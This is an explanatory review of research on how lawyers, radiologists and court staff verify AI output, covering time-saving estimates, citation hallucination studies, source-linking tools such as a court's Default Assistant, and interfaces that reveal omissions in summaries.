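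*Unremarkable AI* (Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman, 2019) describes a prototype tool for doctors deciding whether to implant a mechanical heart pump. Earlier fieldwork had found that doctors were rarely at a computer when they made this decision and saw little need for software to help them. But they discussed patients in regular meetings, using slides that somebody had to prepare. The prototype made these slides automatically and placed a prediction of the patient's outcome in a corner. This gave doctors a reason to open the tool even if they didn't want its advice. Doctors who saw the prototype said they would be more likely to use advice in that form, but the study did not test whether their decisions improved.

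For *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants and analysed data from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI bookkeeping software. Firms using the AI closed their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept more detailed ledgers. Accountants who used AI reported supporting 55% more clients a week, and moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as client communication and quality control. Busier or more capable accountants may have adopted AI sooner, which could explain some of the differences in the survey.

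Sorting transactions is a good task to give AI because each entry is small and the accountant can check it against a bank record or invoice. She can also find some mistakes later, when she reconciles the books with the bank statement. Auditors have no equivalent record for management's estimates, so the gains in bookkeeping are weak evidence that AI would save time in that part of an audit.

### Estimating the time for each part

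Cheong and colleagues propose a four-step guide to dividing work between people and AI. A designer identifies the parts that AI could do or assist with, decides where human attention is most valuable, lists the risks, and looks for ways to reduce them. Cheong and colleagues criticise the instruction to verify all AI output as too vague to help. Checking the citations in a motion might take two hours, which is far less work than checking whether a tool flagged the right events in 200 hours of video.

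A rough calculation makes the comparison easier. For each part of the task, the designer estimates how long a person takes to do it by hand (*h*), read the AI's output (*r*) and check it (*c*), and how often the output fails so badly that she has to redo the part (*p*). The average time with AI is

*r* + *c* + *p* × *h*

Suppose a task takes a lawyer 30 minutes by hand. With AI, the lawyer spends 4 minutes reading the output and 10 minutes checking it, and has to redo one output in five by hand. The average is 4 + 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 20 minutes, which saves 10 minutes. If checking takes 22 minutes instead, the average is 32 minutes, which is slower than doing the task by hand.

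| | Reading | Checking | Chance of a full redo | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | – | – | – | 30 minutes |
| AI, quick to check | 4 | 10 | 20% | 20 minutes |
| AI, slow to check | 4 | 22 | 20% | 32 minutes |
| AI, slow to check but never wrong | 4 | 22 | 0% | 26 minutes |

In this example, making the output easier to check saves more time than making the model perfect. Cutting the check from 22 minutes to 10 saves 12 minutes, while eliminating every failure saves only 6, because the lawyer still has to check the output to know it is right. A tool with a 10-minute check could fail slightly more than half the time and still break even.

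The designer should make these estimates for each part separately, because a gain on one part can hide a loss on another. Suppose a lawyer needs 30 minutes to draw up a table of a company's shareholders and 60 to judge whether any of them is a front for someone else. With AI, the table takes 8.5 minutes on average, including reading, checking and occasional redos. The AI's opinion about hidden owners takes 3 minutes to read, but she still needs the full 60 minutes to investigate. Using AI for both parts takes 71.5 minutes, which is less than the original 90 but more than the 68.5 she would need if she used it only for the table.

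The formula leaves out other time a lawyer may need, such as time to write instructions or remove client details. It also assumes that every failure means redoing the whole task, though many need only a small repair. Some tasks take much longer than the average. In the 20-minute example, one task in five takes 44 minutes, because the lawyer reads and checks the output and then does the whole job herself. A lawyer with 30 minutes left before a deadline can't rely on the average.

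The formula's most serious omission is the failures she misses, since it assumes she catches them all. If she catches 60% of them, she redoes only 12% of the tasks instead of 20%, and the average time falls from 20 minutes to 17.6. She appears more productive because 8% of her tasks now go out wrong. Anyone who measures time saved should also measure the errors that remain and compare them with the errors people make by hand.

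### The verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues that as AI makes lawyers more efficient, they have a correspondingly greater need to verify its output by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible. He reasons that AI models cannot determine whether a statement is true and lawyers cannot see how a model produced it, yet lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court. In a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review.

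Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, a column on his paper, goes further and says that verification takes more time than AI saves. The columnist imagines AI replacing ten hours of legal research and producing 25 citations. He thinks checking them could easily take eight hours or more, which is about 19 minutes per citation. That is plausible if each case needs careful reading, but at 5 minutes each the check would take about two hours. The columnist's conclusion depends almost entirely on the time per citation, which nobody measured.

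Yuvaraj defines net value as the efficiency gain minus the cost of verification, the same comparison as above. But under this definition, checking time doesn't have to rise in proportion to the time saved. A lawyer needs the same few minutes to confirm a quotation whether the surrounding paragraph would have taken her ten minutes or an hour to write. Yuvaraj is right that more important work needs more checking, though this is also true of a junior colleague's draft.

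He supports his case with a study in which tools made for law firms gave false or inaccurate information 17% to 33% of the time. The tests date from 2024, so the results may not apply to current products. Even if a third of outputs needed a full redo, the quick-to-check task would take about 24 minutes on average, still less than 30. An error rate that high is alarming if nobody checks the output, but it does not by itself cancel the time saved.

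The critic in Slaw objects that Yuvaraj offers no measurements of lawyers at work and that lawyers already check everything, including memos by juniors. The critic also argues that editing a draft is faster than writing from nothing, but gives no timings either. The commenter who disagreed makes the better point that a lawyer may search for a long time before she can be sure an invented case does not exist. If she knows that her database covers the court in question, though, one failed search may be enough.

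A lawyer has to read the cases she cites whether or not she uses AI, so AI doesn't add this work, but the reading limits how much time AI can save. If reading those cases would take six of the columnist's ten hours, AI can save at most the other four, however quickly it finds the cases and writes the memo.

The paradox is most convincing for errors of omission. If the lawyer has to repeat a 30-minute search to confirm that it is complete, the total is at least 34 minutes, and a faster AI cannot bring it below 30. This may be why Han and colleagues heard from lawyers both that AI drafts saved time and that tracing the sources of AI claims could take longer than verifying them manually. The lawyers were describing different tasks, and nobody timed either task.

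Watching all 200 hours of video to check the tool would defeat its purpose, but a defender with hundreds of clients was never going to watch it all. Suppose she would have watched the 20 hours that the police report pointed to. If she still watches those and spends two more hours on moments the AI flagged, she saves no time but may find evidence that the police left out. If she watches only the flagged moments, she saves 18 hours but may miss something she would previously have seen. Yuvaraj does not distinguish between these two uses in the argument, but the difference could decide her client's case.

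### Dividing cases between the AI and the professional

So far, a person has checked every output. An organisation could instead send some cases entirely to the AI and others entirely to a professional, which would save the time spent checking the AI's cases.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested how AI predictions affect radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists read cases with and without the predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their accuracy, but on average the predictions did not, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

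The researchers identified two mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment. The radiologists gave the prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent evidence although both opinions came from the same image. If a faint shadow has misled the radiologist, it may well have misled the AI too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, it would usually be best to give each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI advice. They based this on experimental data, not on a trial in which the AI read patients' scans without a doctor. Dividing cases this way would also require a way to tell in advance which ones the AI handles well.

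The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious division of work between AI and radiologists in a working breast-screening programme. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups in 2021 and 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists in this group could see the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

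Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group than in the standard group. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the standard group, with almost the same rate of false positives (1.5% and 1.4%). Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the higher detection rate does not prove that screening improved. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment, and which include cancers that the screening missed.

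In results published in January 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

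MASAI is strong evidence for using AI to decide how much human attention each case receives. It does not test the full separation that Agarwal and colleagues favoured, because a radiologist read every mammogram and saw the AI's advice. The trial also can't show how much of the gain came from sending high-risk scans to a second reader and how much came from the marks, so a hospital that adopted only the marks could not assume it would get the same results.

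Lawyers could divide discovery in a similar way, with one person skimming the records that a tool ranks low and two reading those it ranks high. But staff in screening programmes learn about many of their misses when a woman later develops cancer, whereas a defender may never learn that a useful recording went unwatched. To look for misses, the defender would have to review a random sample of the records the tool ranked low. If she reviewed 300 and found nothing useful, she could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the low-ranked records were useful, though in a pile of 90,000 that could still be almost 900 records.

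## Linking each claim to its source

A designer can make checking faster by putting the evidence beside the claim. A *source link* connects a statement in the output to the exact passage that is supposed to support it. If the link opens only the first page of a 40-page judgment, the lawyer still has to find the passage.

### What the reader has to establish

Before a lawyer relies on a cited case, she needs to know that it exists, that it contains any words quoted from it, that it supports the claim, and that it is still good law. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) collects court filings that failed on the first three points. In one, a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision under a Westlaw number that belongs to a federal case from New York. In another, a plaintiff quoted a sentence that does not appear in the Supreme Court ruling he named. In a defamation suit,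 a lawyer cited a real decision for a rule about what the plaintiff must prove, but the decision does not discuss that subject.

A source link lets a lawyer check that a quotation is accurate and that the passage supports the claim. It doesn't show whether the case is still good law, because the text of a decision doesn't change when it is overruled. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that an authority also has to fit the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. For example, a sound Texas ruling doesn't bind a New York court. Designers should therefore show the court, the date and the decision's later history next to the passage.

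Readers also need to see the text around the passage. Judges often set out the losing side's argument before rejecting it, so a highlighted sentence can state the opposite of what the court decided.

### Real citations that mislead

The error rate of 17% to 33% that Yuvaraj used comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025). In 2024 the researchers put about 200 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, three research tools that fetch documents before they answer. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers correct and properly supported, against 42% for Westlaw's tool. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

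Some of the wrong answers cited real cases. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge. In another answer, it applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer linked to a later case that described *Casey* and had not itself been overturned. A lawyer who checked only whether the linked case was still valid would have missed the error.

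LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues accept that the claim was true in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents, but point out that a tool could meet the same standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. They think real citations that mislead may be more dangerous than invented ones because readers are less likely to notice them.

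These results are now dated. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the researchers appear to have tested older versions of the products. About a quarter of their questions either contained a false premise or asked for a simple fact, such as who wrote an opinion, so the overall rate depends partly on the mix of questions they chose.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test of a narrower task in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*. They put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance to Westlaw's and LexisNexis's survey tools, which compare the law across all American states. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with the 50% that answering yes every time would have scored.

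Asked whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits, Westlaw AI wrongly answered yes for 20 states. It cited real statutes that permit something else, such as deducting unpaid child support or recovering overpaid unemployment benefits. A lawyer who confirmed only that each statute existed would have accepted all 20 answers.

The test has weaknesses that probably made the commercial tools look worse than they are. Westlaw limited each question to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it. They took the correct answers from a government survey that turned out to have gaps, and they corrected the scores fully only for STARA, a rival tool that some of them had helped to build. The correction raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. In the smaller sample where they checked all three tools, though, only 5 of Westlaw AI's 47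 apparent false positives were correct.

That correction was possible because each of STARA's answers linked to the statute it cited, so the researchers could look it up. STARA had answered yes 181 times where the government survey indicated no. In 135 of those cases, STARA was right and the government's lawyers had missed the provision. Source links can therefore help a reader accept a surprising answer as well as reject a wrong one.

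Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three specialist legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, in July 2025. ChatGPT scored 80% on accuracy, and the specialist products scored between 78% and 81%. The specialist products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their cited sources. This suggests that a legal database improves the citations more than the answers. However, neither Westlaw nor Lexis took part, and vendors could withdraw before publication. Vals AI also removed links to proprietary sources before the evaluators saw the answers, so the scores do not measure how easily a lawyer could have followed those links.

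### Citing after, during or before writing

A tool can add citations after, during or before writing the answer. If it adds them afterwards, it searches for passages that match each part of the finished answer. Because each claim is already fixed, the search may return the nearest available passage even if nothing supports it. If the tool cites while it writes, the model generates the citation markers along with the sentences, and it can choose the wrong marker just as it can choose the wrong word.

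In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) proposed selecting the evidence before writing. Their model picks short passages from the documents, groups them into a plan with one group per sentence, and writes each sentence from its group. The selected passages become the citations. The researchers compared this with a method that cites while writing, and asked people to judge whether the cited text fully supported each sentence. They did not test adding citations after writing.

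| | Citing while writing | Citing before writing |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions: sentences fully supported | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Answers to questions: time to check | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Summaries: sentences fully supported | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Summaries: time to check | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |

Checking took roughly half the time with the evidence-first method, but that method also cited short passages, while the other cited whole documents. Much of the time saved probably comes from having far less to read, rather than from the order of the steps.

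Summaries may also have done worse because they cited single highlighted phrases, which are less likely than whole documents to contain everything in a sentence. Of the 109 sentences that evaluators judged unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same sentence of the source or a neighbouring one. A link that opens the original page with the passage highlighted would let a reader find such details quickly.

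### The Default Assistant

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff made because the defendant has not responded. Many of these plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders and sue to collect them. The defendant isn't there to point out mistakes, so court staff have to find them. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

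In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as an expired time limit for suing. Another 10% should have ended in a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment. The researchers then worked with the court's judges and lawyers to build the Default Assistant, which checks a case against seven requirements and recommends whether to treat each as satisfied.

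It works in five steps:

1. Software turns the filings, which average about 55 pages and include scans, into text. It keeps the layout of tables and divides the text at the original page breaks.
2. For each question, a search retrieves the 4 or 10 pages closest to it in meaning.
3. The language model GPT-4.1 copies out the quotes and tables it needs to answer.
4. A program looks for each quote in the filing, ignoring spacing and tolerating small differences, and looks for tables by their values. It replaces the model's copy with the filing's own text and discards anything it can't find.
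5. The model receives only the passages that survived, and writes a recommendation with a short explanation that cites them.

The fourth step is ordinary text matching, which prevents the tool from showing quotes the model invented. It doesn't check whether a real quote answers the question, whether the search missed the right page, or whether the model overlooked a passage that contradicts the one it chose. Matching relies on the converted text, so a digit that the software misread in a scan would pass. A reviewer can catch that mistake only by looking at the original page.

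The screen divides each requirement into smaller questions. One question is whether the complaint gives the date of the defendant's last payment. Beneath it, the reviewer sees the recommendation ("Satisfied"), a one-sentence explanation with the date, and the quoted sentence from page 2 of the complaint. Opening the citation shows that page of the original PDF, usually with the passage highlighted. The reviewer must then select "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" herself.

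Worledge and colleagues extracted the quotes first partly because, they say, Slobodkin and colleagues had found that this produced fewer unsupported claims. That result held for answering questions but not for writing summaries. Deciding whether a filing contains a date is much closer to answering a question than to summarizing, so the choice still seems reasonable.

### The trial with law students

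The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, partly designed by one of the court's research attorneys. They randomly assigned the students to review cases with or without the assistant, allowing up to ten minutes per case. The analysis covers 408 case evaluations, 204 in each group. That total is about half of what 66 students reviewing 12 cases each would produce, and the paper does not explain the difference. Three trained research assistants had reviewed each case, and their majority view counted as the right answer.

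Average accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant. Time per requirement fell by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%, from about 49 seconds to 37. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant difference from the unaided students.

| Requirement | Defects | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with assistant | Assistant alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date proven and suit in time | 32 | 78% | 88%* | 87% | 34%* |
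| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% | 95%* | 94% | 30%* |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% | 92%* | 89% | 31%* |
| Record of every owner of the debt | 6 | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30%* |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24%* |

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake. Missing a defect harms the defendant, and rejecting a sound filing delays the plaintiff. The published rates imply the following totals for the 1,428 decisions in each group.

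| | Unaided | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed (out of 89) | 22 | 14 |
| Satisfied requirements wrongly rejected | 145 | 77 |
| **All wrong decisions** | **167** | **91** |

Almost nine-tenths of the improvement came from rejecting fewer sound filings. But the court granted all 92 requests that the researchers sampled, including six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. Staff who almost never reject a filing have few wrongful rejections to avoid, so the benefit there would have to come mainly from finding more defects.

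The trial offers some hope of that. When the amount requested did not match the complaint, unaided students noticed in 11 of 18 cases and assisted students in 17, which accounts for six of the eight extra defects that the assisted group found. Accuracy on this requirement barely changed because the assisted students also raised more false alarms. A person whose wages a debt buyer can seize would probably accept more false alarms if students missed fewer defects.

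Judging by its accuracy, the assistant gave roughly 100 wrong recommendations. Worledge and colleagues report that students using it caught most of them. But unaided students tended to do somewhat better on the same decisions, which suggests that the assistant led a few students into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. The aided students also rejected some correct recommendations. If they followed fewer than half of the 100 wrong ones, at least 40 or so of their 91 wrong decisions came from overriding a correct one.

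Students using the assistant were correct about 94% of the time, compared with about 93% for the assistant alone, a difference that could be due to chance. On the amount requested, the students did slightly worse than the assistant alone.

The trial compared the whole tool with no tool, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the source links. The assisted students also saw a sidebar with the original lender's name and the account number, which the AI had extracted. A third group that saw the recommendations without the quotes would have helped to isolate the effect of the links. An earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, which the paper describes, gives some support for the links. In that study, 206 law students read legal complaints, and AI highlighting cut their time by 30% without any measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

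Results in court could also differ because staff know the task better than the students did and work much faster. Even with the assistant, the students took about 37 seconds per requirement. Staff who check a dozen requirements in four minutes have about 20 seconds for each, so they might accept recommendations without opening the links. The unaided students also had a checklist of requirements that is not part of the court's standard procedure and may have improved their work. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. Two requirements had no defects, and a third had only six. Habits may also change over months of use, and the researchers plan a year-long study with the court.

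### Slow to find, quick to check

Accuracy improved most clearly for the date of the last payment, the balance and the debtor's address. Each is a single fact that may be anywhere in the complaint or its exhibits. A reviewer without a link has to search dozens of pages for it, while a reviewer with one only has to read a highlighted line. In terms of the earlier formula, doing the task by hand takes much longer than checking the output.

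Links to evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt saved little time because the reviewer already knows where to look. Links also take her to the ownership documents, but a debt may pass through several companies, and she still has to work out whether each sale connects to the next.

With links, students checked the sworn declaration in 30% less time, but accuracy rose only to 99% because unaided students were already right 97% of the time. Because links can save time on one requirement and prevent errors on another, designers should measure time and accuracy separately.

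A quick check also requires a passage that the assistant can highlight. If the assistant recommends "Not Satisfied" because it found no evidence of the debtor's address, no highlighted line can prove that the evidence is missing, so the reviewer has to search the file.

Software that records a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note could use links in the same way. If the draft says that a patient stopped taking her blood thinner two weeks ago, a link to that moment in the recording would let the doctor replay ten seconds instead of searching a 20-minute conversation. But if the patient corrected herself later, a link to her first remark would mislead the doctor, much as a link to an overruled case misleads a lawyer. The doctor would also have to check from memory any findings the doctor didn't say aloud, because they wouldn't be in the recording.

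### Whether software can check citations

Lawyers who draft with a general chatbot often have no source links, and they still need to check the citations it gives. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT. The share of citations that were invented or carried the wrong case name fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. These results are less encouraging than those of the recent analysis of academic references, though the newest model tested dates from late 2025.

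To test whether AI can find such errors, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short texts. Most were excerpts from appeal briefs written before 2022. The researchers altered half of these excerpts by inventing citations, swapping case names, changing page references, replacing a word or two in quotations, or reversing what a case had decided. They also included 300 case descriptions that language models had written, most of them wrong. Several AI systems searched the web and CourtListener to find the errors in 390 of the texts. The table shows the results for two of these systems, and for GPT-5 without search, converted to numbers per 100 errors.

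| | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58 | 42 | 100 |
| GPT-5 with search | 84 | 16 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with search | 63 | 37 | 20 |

GPT-5 found more errors than Claude, but most of its warnings were false. Claude's warnings were usually right, but it missed more than a third of the errors. The two systems used different software to plan their searches, so the comparison isn't purely between the models.

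False alarms would be a bigger nuisance in practice, because about a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong, while a careful lawyer's brief should contain far fewer errors. Suppose a brief has 100 citations and one is wrong. If each warning concerns a different citation and Claude raises false alarms at the same rate as in the test, it would flag about six sound citations and have a 63% chance of flagging the bad one. The lawyer could check the flagged citations first but would still need to check the rest.

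With search, GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misdescribed cases, but only 53% of the wrong page references. The altered quotations may have been easy to find because a text search reveals a changed word. Wrong page references were hard to find mainly because the page numbers of many cases are available only on Westlaw and Lexis. About a fifth of the opinions the systems retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

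Gaps in free databases also produced false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that could not be found on CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, flagged 66% of them as errors, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and confirmed many of the others elsewhere. A checker should report "not found in this database" separately from "does not exist", and name the database so that the lawyer can judge whether the case should be in it. Canadian lawyers have less of this problem because one free service, CanLII, covers all the country's courts.

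Some failures look fixable. Liu and colleagues examined the invented citations, wrong names and altered quotations that GPT-5 had missed. In 37% of cases, it had reached its limit of 30 steps before finishing. In another 31%, it had stopped early, overlooked a citation or returned its answer in an unusable format. Whole briefs will be harder for such systems to check because they can contain many more citations. The test excerpts typically contained two, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

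The checker also found over ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, so it can be useful even when no AI wrote the draft. Williams considers citation checking a well-defined task with adequate software. Most of the systems in the test found over 80% of the invented citations, which supports his view when the task is checking whether a case exists. The test gives his view much less support when the task is checking whether an exact page backs up the claim.

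### Commercial citation checkers

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis own the databases that the systems in this test lacked, and both sell automated checking, though their descriptions of it are marketing claims. In *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It*, Colbert (2026), who heads Thomson Reuters' litigation product, says that the company's citator, KeyCite, flags cases that courts have overruled in part, and that a "citation ledger" confirms that the AI read each source it used. A function called Verify, launched in February 2026, places each assertion in a research report beside the relevant passages. Another product checks a whole brief for misrepresentations of the law.

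In *From Chat to Work*, Dickason (2026), LexisNexis's chief technology officer, describes the company's equivalent, Shepard's Verify. A lawyer uploads a brief, and the software checks whether each cited case exists, whether it is still valid and how later courts have treated it. Dickason does not mention a check on whether the case supports the claim, so the lawyer would still have to do that.

Full databases should help models get page numbers and obscure cases right. They are less likely to stop a model from misreading a case. A record that the software opened a document also doesn't show that it described the document correctly. Neither company's article gives the share of errors its checker finds or the rate of false alarms, so a firm can't tell from them how much reading it could safely skip.

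Colbert says the risk of errors comes from tools built on open-web material rather than authoritative legal sources. But the tools Magesh and colleagues tested in 2024 drew on their vendors' own databases and still made mistakes. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

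## Showing what the AI left out

A source link starts from a sentence in the output, so it can't lead a reader to anything the output doesn't mention. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) gives an example in which Glassman searched Google to find out how a mother's age affects her chance of having twins. Google's AI answer gave rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for women over 35. The figures seemed high, but they fitted her belief that older mothers have more twins, and a second automatic answer further down the page repeated them.

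When she opened the source, she found that the figures covered only women using assisted reproduction. Both answers had also left out the row for women under 35, who had the highest rate. The figures matched the source, so checking them one by one would not have exposed the problem. The link helped only because the missing row was next to the highlighted passage.

Design guidelines often recommend an easy way to dismiss or correct AI output. Glassman and colleagues argue that before a person can correct an AI's choice, she has to notice it and know enough to judge it. They call an interface *AI-resilient* if it lets her do both without much extra work.

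*An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (Gu, Arawjo and colleagues, 2024) compares a summary to an inbox with a spam filter. You can't tell from the inbox which genuine messages the filter removed. An email program keeps those messages in a spam folder, but a summary has no equivalent, so readers can find omissions only by comparing the summary with something outside it.

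### Fading words instead of cutting them

A tool can help someone skim a document without removing anything from it. Gu and colleagues developed *grammar-preserving text saliency modulation*, which shows less important words in lighter grey. Every word stays legible, and the darkest words form complete sentences, so a reader can skim those and look at the paler words when she needs them. The method works in five steps:

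1. The language model GPT-4 receives a paragraph and deletes words that add little to its meaning. It does this eight times, producing eight versions.
2. A program compares each version with the original and reverses any words the model added or changed.
3. The program scores each version on its grammar, how close it is in meaning to the original, how little the model rewrote and how near it is to 85% of the previous length. It keeps the best one.
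4. The best version goes through the same process again, until the model finds nothing more to delete.
5. The screen shows the original paragraph. Words that the model deleted in the first round are palest, and words it never deleted are black.

Suppose a lease lets a tenant leave on sixty days' notice if she has paid all the rent due. A summary might mention the sixty days and omit the condition. The fading method might also treat the condition as a minor detail, but the reader would still see it in grey beside the right it limits. The method also keeps the original wording. Swoopes and colleagues, who showed it to lawyers along with other prototypes, point out that even the difference between "will" and "shall" can matter in a legal document.

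Gu and colleagues tested the method on 18 people, who read passages of about 450 words from a graduate admissions exam and answered four questions on each. Readers scored higher with the fading and took 8 minutes 7 seconds on average, compared with 9 minutes 15 seconds with plain text. Fading the wrong words can be worse than fading none. When the researchers faded the most common words instead, which made a similar share of words pale, readers scored lower than with plain text.

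Glassman and colleagues, who all helped develop the method, believe it fully meets their standard for AI-resilience. The test doesn't show this, because it didn't measure whether readers noticed an important detail that the software had wrongly faded. The software also took two to three minutes to prepare the text for each task, longer than the minute it saved, so a firm would have to process its documents in advance to save time.

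### Highlighting a legal complaint

Highlighting also keeps the full text. In the experiment mentioned earlier (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024, *Building a Better Lawyer*), 206 law students read three complaints, the documents that start lawsuits, and answered questions about them in early 2022. The researchers randomly assigned the students to work with AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time they needed by 30%.

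Students with only the highlighting averaged 941 seconds, compared with 1,338 seconds for students without AI. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. Students with both highlighting and a summary took longer than those with only the highlighting, though the evidence for that difference was weaker.

When the model wrote its one-sentence summary, it gave each word of the complaint a numerical weight, and the interface highlighted the words with higher weights in darker blue. The summary and the highlighting came from the same calculation, but only the highlighting saved time.

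The summaries were too brief to help much with the questions. One summary contained only the claim that the defendant had wrongfully tried to collect a debt by giving the plaintiff false and misleading information, but one question asked in which state the debt company had an address for service. The lack of benefit is therefore weak evidence about the longer summaries that current models write. Every student could also read the whole complaint, so the experiment can't show what a reader loses when a summary replaces the document.

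Nielsen and colleagues found no sign that highlighting makes readers skip what the AI leaves unmarked, which would make omissions worse. Highlighting didn't change how likely students were to scroll to the end of a complaint, and a companion study found that it didn't change the share of time they spent on each section. But keeping the full text on the screen doesn't ensure that people read it. In one complaint, only about 15% of students reached what the researchers counted as the end.

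The researchers used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had both judged good enough to publish, and 58 of the 100 they considered qualified. They therefore didn't test what happens when the highlighting misses an important paragraph. Such misses are a concern because the mammogram readers looked less at cancers that the AI had failed to flag. Two of the four authors worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, though its contract with the researchers guaranteed their academic freedom.

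### Comparing a summary with a list of facts

A lawyer with many long deposition transcripts may need summaries, even if marked text is safer. A deposition is sworn testimony that a witness gives before trial, and its transcript can run to hundreds of pages. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype that compares a summary with a list of facts from the transcript.

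A language model first extracts the facts from the testimony, giving the page and line numbers for each. A model then marks each fact as fully present in the summary, partly present or missing, and identifies any missing part. The lawyer can click on a fact to read the testimony and decide whether to add it. If she has two summaries, the screen shows which facts appear in both, in only one or in neither.

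The prototype also checks the summary's own claims. In one example, the summary mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The cited testimony supports the amount but doesn't say the policy was life insurance, so the tool marks the citation as insufficient.

Farzi and colleagues report no test with users, so nobody knows whether the prototype helps lawyers find omissions. The list of missing facts is likely to be too long. If a transcript contains 300 facts and a short summary covers 60, the screen would show 240 missing facts, of which perhaps three matter. Farzi and colleagues want to let users mark facts as vital, which would shorten the list but require the lawyer to know which facts to look for.

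The list can also have gaps because a language model writes it. If the model misses a witness's remark that she never signed the contract, the remark may be missing from both the list and the summary, with no warning to the lawyer. Glassman and colleagues point out that a second AI feature may help a user catch more errors but can also introduce new ones. A lawyer could test the list by choosing ten transcript pages at random and checking whether the list includes the important facts on them.

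Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tested a way to detect whether a summary omits a particular fact. Their software changes that fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. A large drop suggests that the summary includes the fact.

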